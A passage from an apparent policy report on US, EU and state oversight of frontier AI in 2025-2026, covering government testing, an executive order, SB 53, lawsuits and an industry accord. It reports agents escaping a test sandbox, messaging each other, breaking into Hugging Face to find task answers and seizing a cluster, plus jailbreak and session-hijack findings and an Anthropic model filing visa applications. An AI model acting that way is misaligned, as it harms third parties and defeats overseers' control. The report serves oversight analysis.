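Public pressure of this kind can work without a law, because a company that the White House names as the exception has to explain why. It also makes the word "voluntary" less accurate, particularly for companies that sell to the government. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Its findings could eventually have some effect on sales, since an agency can decline to buy a model even though CAISI cannot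 stop its release.

### Tests of Chinese models

Most of the model evaluations CAISI has published under that name cover developers it has no agreement with. NIST lists reports on several DeepSeek models in 2025, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 later that year. All of these models are open-weight, so CAISI could run them on its own machines without asking for access.

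The 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI's mission includes assessing the competition with China, so it had an interest in a result that favoured American developers. But AISI later found similarly weak safeguards on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which makes the general finding easier to believe.

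DeepSeek and Z.ai do not appear to have changed their models in response to these reports. The reports are more useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model. An American hospital that reads one, for example, may choose another product or add its own filters.

### The repair of ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's clearest influence on a product came through its agreement with OpenAI, which released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to an account OpenAI published that September, early access helped CAISI staff understand how the system worked, and they then attacked the released version. They found two weaknesses that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take control of a user's session and act as that user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing both within one business day.

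The evidence for the repair comes mostly from OpenAI. NIST's announcement that CAISI was working with leading American developers under Trump's AI Action Plan supports the claim that OpenAI and CAISI collaborated. Nobody outside the two organizations seems to have checked the repaired product or confirmed how long the fix took. But OpenAI had little reason to invent the weaknesses, because admitting to them was mildly embarrassing.

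By this account, CAISI found the weaknesses after the launch, when customers were already using the vulnerable product. That makes the promise of access after release look more valuable than it did in 2024. An agent's security depends partly on the websites, accounts and software it works with, and testers can examine these more realistically once the product is running.

### The order that Trump withdrew

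The agreements left much to each company's discretion, and Mythos led officials to want a more regular process. In the last week of April 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

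Trump intended to sign an executive order on 21 May but decided not to at the last moment. According to the law firm Crowell's briefing *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), he was concerned that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

It is hard to establish what changed between the May draft and the signed order, because the White House does not appear to have published the draft. Crowell wrote that the signed order was similar to the draft and kept many of its features, but did not list the differences. The signed order does not require the Pentagon to test models used by governments, but that plan may never have been in the draft. The signed order also contains a clause against mandatory licensing, which would have addressed Trump's objection if the draft lacked one.

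### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The third section of the signed order covers frontier models. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They could share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

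The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications for American intelligence, makes the final determination after consulting other officials. Read literally, the order could mean that the director sets the threshold, but Crowell and other law firms took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

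The same agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

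Under the text, the 30 days end with the release to partners, although many summaries say they end with the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order does not require a developer to fix a problem or postpone a release if a model does badly in testing. It is largely meant to help others defend themselves, which, if it works, could reduce the harm a model does without changing the model. Crowell wrote that the White House wanted the government to use the 30 days to find and repair weaknesses that such models could exploit. Another section creates a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate finding and patching software flaws, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive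 tools.

Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would permit it. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought officials had mishandled its model could not sue under the order itself.

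Crowell judged that the order went further than Biden's, which had never encouraged companies to hand over the models themselves. Trump's order does go further on access, but it requires nothing of companies, whereas Biden's required them to report. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that any mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, so a later Congress could build on the order even though it rejects licensing.

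### Government pressure before the framework existed

Before the agencies had finished the framework, the administration had already changed how two companies released their models.

| Model | What the government did | Effect on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals | In effect a worldwide shutdown until Anthropic had strengthened security |
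| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Pressed OpenAI in June to begin with organisations that officials had vetted | A restricted release first, then a wider one on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before its release in July | None reported |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by legal force rather than voluntary agreement, using export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explained that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users and so had to shut off access for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials then worked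 with Anthropic to improve security before the models returned. The government therefore changed the models' availability and probably their safeguards.

OpenAI's case is more relevant to what a government request can achieve. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this vetting to become the long-term norm. OpenAI attributed the narrower release to the government at the time and disliked having to make it, which is strong evidence that the government influenced the decision. The wider release was delayed by about two weeks.

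But OpenAI agreed only two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, when refusing would have looked risky. When Trump signed the order, a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that it created an involuntary system of preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he concluded that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Reddy likewise wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models.

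Both accounts overstate the order's role. The framework did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department could have used export controls without the order. The administration seems to have been improvising. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

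### The framework of August 2026

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They had not seen the final details when officials briefed the industry on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing.

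The US finalized its voluntary AI safety tests just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the new tests and his company's coming models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official gave no immediate details of the measurements or of how the government would report results.

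What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these points:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two.
- Open models are outside its scope, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
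- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Testing a late version shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to do more than adjust safeguards. Retraining a model in the last 30 days before release would usually delay it.

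The rule on employees could be important, but the published accounts do not make clear whose employees it limits. If it limits the developer's own staff, it would be one of the few instruments to affect how a company uses a model internally, and a month of restrictions would be a serious burden for a company that relied on its newest model for research. If it limits government staff, it only protects the company's secrets.

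The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because the weeks before release are the only chance to stop a dangerous one from spreading. The administration may have reasoned that restricting American open models would leave the market to Chinese ones. Limiting access to an open model during a staged release would also have been difficult.

### Why the text is still secret

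The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The reply doesn't explain why officials kept the text private.

Pressure to release the framework grew over the next two months. On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on both the left and right wanted to see it. The next day, CBS News (2026) confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that were still unsettled, such as which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with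 foreign governments. The last question already mattered in practice, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. The White House does not appear to have published an official text since.

It also became less certain that CAISI would publish its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the model's release in August, so the pause had either ended by then or did not apply to Chinese models.

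### Which models have gone through it

Neither the government nor any developer has publicly identified a model that went through the completed framework. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 came before it was completed. Mythos 5.1 is a plausible candidate because its September release was limited to American organisations. But Anthropic had been restricting its strongest cyber models since April for its own reasons, so the limited release may be unrelated to the framework.

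There is no documented case of the framework delaying a release or leading a developer to strengthen a safeguard, though one could have gone unreported because tests can be secret and results private. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror reviews already under way. If they were right, it may mainly have formalized what companies were already doing.

### The case for secrecy and speed

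Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. A hostile government that obtained the tests could learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review. AISI withholds its most sensitive tests for similar reasons. The NSA is also a natural choice to write the tests because it knows more about serious cyberattacks than any civilian agency.

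The government could publish how developers apply, how officials choose partners and what happens after a bad test result without revealing the test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

The case for speed is more convincing. Biden's reporting rule was still unfinished almost 15 months after he ordered it, and his successor could then abandon it. Trump's agencies had a framework after 60 days. Officials have reason not to wait for a full rule-making when models find software flaws faster than people can patch them, and a 30-day limit keeps the burden on developers fairly small. RANE warned that the administration's moves to restrict releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That criticism applies more to the June shutdown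 than to a review whose length developers know in advance.

### Criticism of the framework's design

The lack of public rules affects smaller companies most. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relayed critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Companies that attended the briefings can plan their releases around the review, while others may be unsure whether their models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that even participants may not know beforehand whether a model will pass a classified threshold. It also noted that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, and that a voluntary system tends to become an expected standard once most companies join. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

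In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, while one set too low would hold up models that posed little risk. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they work for the same administration and may lack the expertise to challenge the NSA's results.

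Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI developers for money, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. Liu also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be cheaper and raise few security concerns. Early access to a strong cyber model is valuable, and a bank or utility that fails to get it currently cannot tell why.

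The order's benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The framework's reported definition may be wider, since it mentions national security risks in general, but the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concluded from press leaks that it still left out many of the main safety concerns. CAISI can test for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements, but they give it no power to delay a release. If a developer has not signed one, the government has no agreed way to examine these risks before the model goes on sale.

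## The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

A developer can legally decline to sign a testing agreement with CAISI. In the European Union and California, companies also write their own safety documents, but regulators can penalise them for failing to meet the underlying legal duties. If legal backing makes promises more effective, the effect should be visible in these two jurisdictions.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

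The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The provider must red-team and otherwise evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks include cyberattack, manipulation and loss of human control.

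The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, goes into more detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part on safety and security.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must prove another way that it meets them. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a signatory can withdraw at any time, though the Act would still apply to it.

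### The Code's safety chapter step by step

The company first writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The framework resembles those promised at Seoul, but it must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Writing the framework does not by itself delay a release or change a safeguard.

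To assess each risk under the Code of Practice, a company tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It compares the result with risk tiers that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the assessment could delay a release. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. The company sets the tiers and makes the judgement, but the AI Office can see its reasoning and challenge it.

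Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, though they cannot block the release. The tests could take weeks and expose weak safeguards. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies could end up using the second exception often, since few organisations can do this work.

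By the time the model goes on sale in the EU, the company must give the AI Office a model report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In some circumstances, the full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company supplies an interim one. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so this step delays a release only if the company has not finished the work.

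**Incident reports.** A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report comes too late to delay the model's release, but it must describe what the company has done in response and could lead to new safeguards or the model's withdrawal.

### Who signed and who refused

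The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit, since the Act requires evaluation but does not expressly require outside evaluators. Meta still has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

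xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials can now demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, order a company to correct a fault and impose fines. They can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

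The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office is not publicly known to have fined a developer, restricted a model or ordered a change to one. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

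Legislators have since postponed parts of the Act, but not these duties. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, until December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now take effect in August 2028.

The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. AISI, by comparison, has over 100 technical staff. To bring in outside expertise, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for six contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five were for work on particular risks, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and the sixth was for software for testing agents. No contractor is known to have published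 an evaluation of a named model or prompted a change to one.

Officials also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers began a few weeks after the break-in. It is also less clear how far the Act applies to an unreleased experimental model.

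### How SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies more discretion than the EU Code does. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use, but each developer decides what to promise on each subject. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement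 about whether it has complied.

As a result, prosecutors do not have to prove that a model was dangerous. If a company's framework promises outside testing of every new model, the company can be penalized for skipping it once. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, puts at up to $1 million per violation.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part in the assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *SB 53* also requires them to send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which voluntary instruments have barely addressed.

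The final law omits the "kill switch" and mandatory outside audits of earlier proposals, as the law firm Steptoe noted. It protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which created a framework for independent assessments, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

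New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to the California law. One change removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
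| In force | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |
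| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

### The first tests of SB 53

Many people expected SB 53 to cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. However, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the law's author, argued that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

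OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents. The proposal covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks, with different safeguards for each tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

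OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not cover loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face break-in had made most urgent. If the accusation is right, OpenAI might only need to publish a few missing ratings, or it might have to carry out assessments it had not done.

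The attorney general is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53. Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost $3 million, a small sum for a company that spends far more to train one model.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California has instead pursued OpenAI under older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued in mid-November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure, closely monitored environments. It also states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

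OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. The case resembles one the FTC could in theory bring over a broken White House pledge. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its models internally, which SB 53's penalties cannot do directly.

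A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued OpenAI on 29 September. Duball described the case as a class action and linked it to SB 53. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group is suing under California's unfair competition law and alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. It also relies on AB 316, which prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

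*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group is seeking a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. Such access is already illegal, but violating a court order could bring faster and heavier sanctions. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group may struggle to show that it was harmed, because its claimed injury is the staff time it spent briefing people about the incident, and Hugging Face has not joined the case.

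On 28 September, Florida's attorney general requested the most drastic remedy in these cases, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If a court granted it, the order would affect training itself. None of the cases is known to have produced a ruling that changed a model.

### Attempts to override state law

A federal law could override these state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and later attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one.

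The law firm Pillsbury reported that the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force, and California has meanwhile moved towards more regulation. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

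### Changes to documents and changes to models

So far, the documented effects of both laws have been mainly on companies' written policies. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet regulatory requirements, and it covers the same four risks as the EU Code. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Neither company has attributed a delayed release or a stronger safeguard to either law. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, but Constantin attributed the rewrite to the incident.

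Voluntary testing has a better record than the new laws of producing specific repairs, such as OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT Agent. Testers gave OpenAI a particular flaw to fix, whereas the laws have so far mostly required companies to describe their own practices. Binding law can also force quick changes, as the export controls on Anthropic's models did in June 2026, but the AI Office has not publicly used its power over particular models.

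Some effects may be hidden because companies' reports to the AI Office are not published and California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 was meant mainly to produce evidence about AI risks on which legislators could base later rules, rather than to change models immediately. By that standard, a useful report is a success even if it does not lead a company to change its model. But the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, so its reporting rules did not cover some of the most important evidence of its first year. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

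### Will companies write weaker frameworks?

Critics of this approach worry that companies will promise less once the state can penalise them for breaking a promise. Under SB 53, a company that pledges to pause development in an emergency takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer pledges avoids. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the rules that it was "totally up to them to choose". Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document and argue that the law does not cover it. Anthropic and OpenAI each use two frameworks, which might allow this. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons.

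Defenders can reply that a modest promise a company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it abandons under pressure. SB 53 also limits how far a company can weaken its framework, because the framework must address every listed subject and the company must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. Binding frameworks are not always weaker than voluntary ones either, since OpenAI's binding framework includes loss of control, which its voluntary framework leaves out.

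The objection is more serious in California than in the EU. If a company's framework covers the required subjects but sets a very high threshold for action, California has little basis for penalising the company. The AI Office can reject the same framework as inadequate, because the AI Act requires the company to reduce systemic risks whatever its framework promises. To use this power, the office needs enough expert staff to recognise a weak framework and must be willing to confront the company that wrote it.

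## The White House accord of September 2026

California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and the EU's enforcement powers did not begin until a few weeks later. The White House responded with another set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page text, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026.

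### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet, left messages for one another in OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. They obtained some private data there, and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

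Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and never planned to release. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

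Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. That account was brief, and Forlini (2026) reported growing calls for a fuller one in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. By 28 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

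OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed warnings. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company had failed to act on several signs.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times published a more damaging account, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees had warned executives by e-mail that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the employees said no extra precautions followed. OpenAI's spokesman replied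 that the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

The two accounts imply different remedies. OpenAI needed better reporting lines if information failed to reach the right people, but if executives knew of the risk and put the schedule first, somebody needed the power to overrule them.

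By late August, OpenAI had made bigger changes to its training and internal testing than any pledge to a government is known to have produced. It had locked away the prototype and paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools during reinforcement learning or tests. Staff had to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. This is OpenAI's own account, and it predates the accord by a month, so the accord cannot have caused the changes.

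Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's.

### What the companies promised

The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company agrees to do four things:

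1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
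4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to them either way.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later announcements list SpaceX as a signatory because xAI is now part of it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and train their own models.

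### What "morally binding" means

Like the 2023 pledges, the accord is not legally binding. It gives nobody the power to sue or punish a company that breaks it, or the job of deciding whether a company has complied. A company that breaks it can expect only blame. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Basu reported, compared it to a constitution, although courts apply a constitution.

Companies can also be blamed for a breach only if somebody notices it, and the government has done more to notice breaches than it did in 2023. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in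 *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". None of the accord's four points mentions reporting incidents, so the task force was already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

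The FTC chairman's role could matter because the agency could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It has not announced any such case, and Duball pointed out that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### The December deadlines

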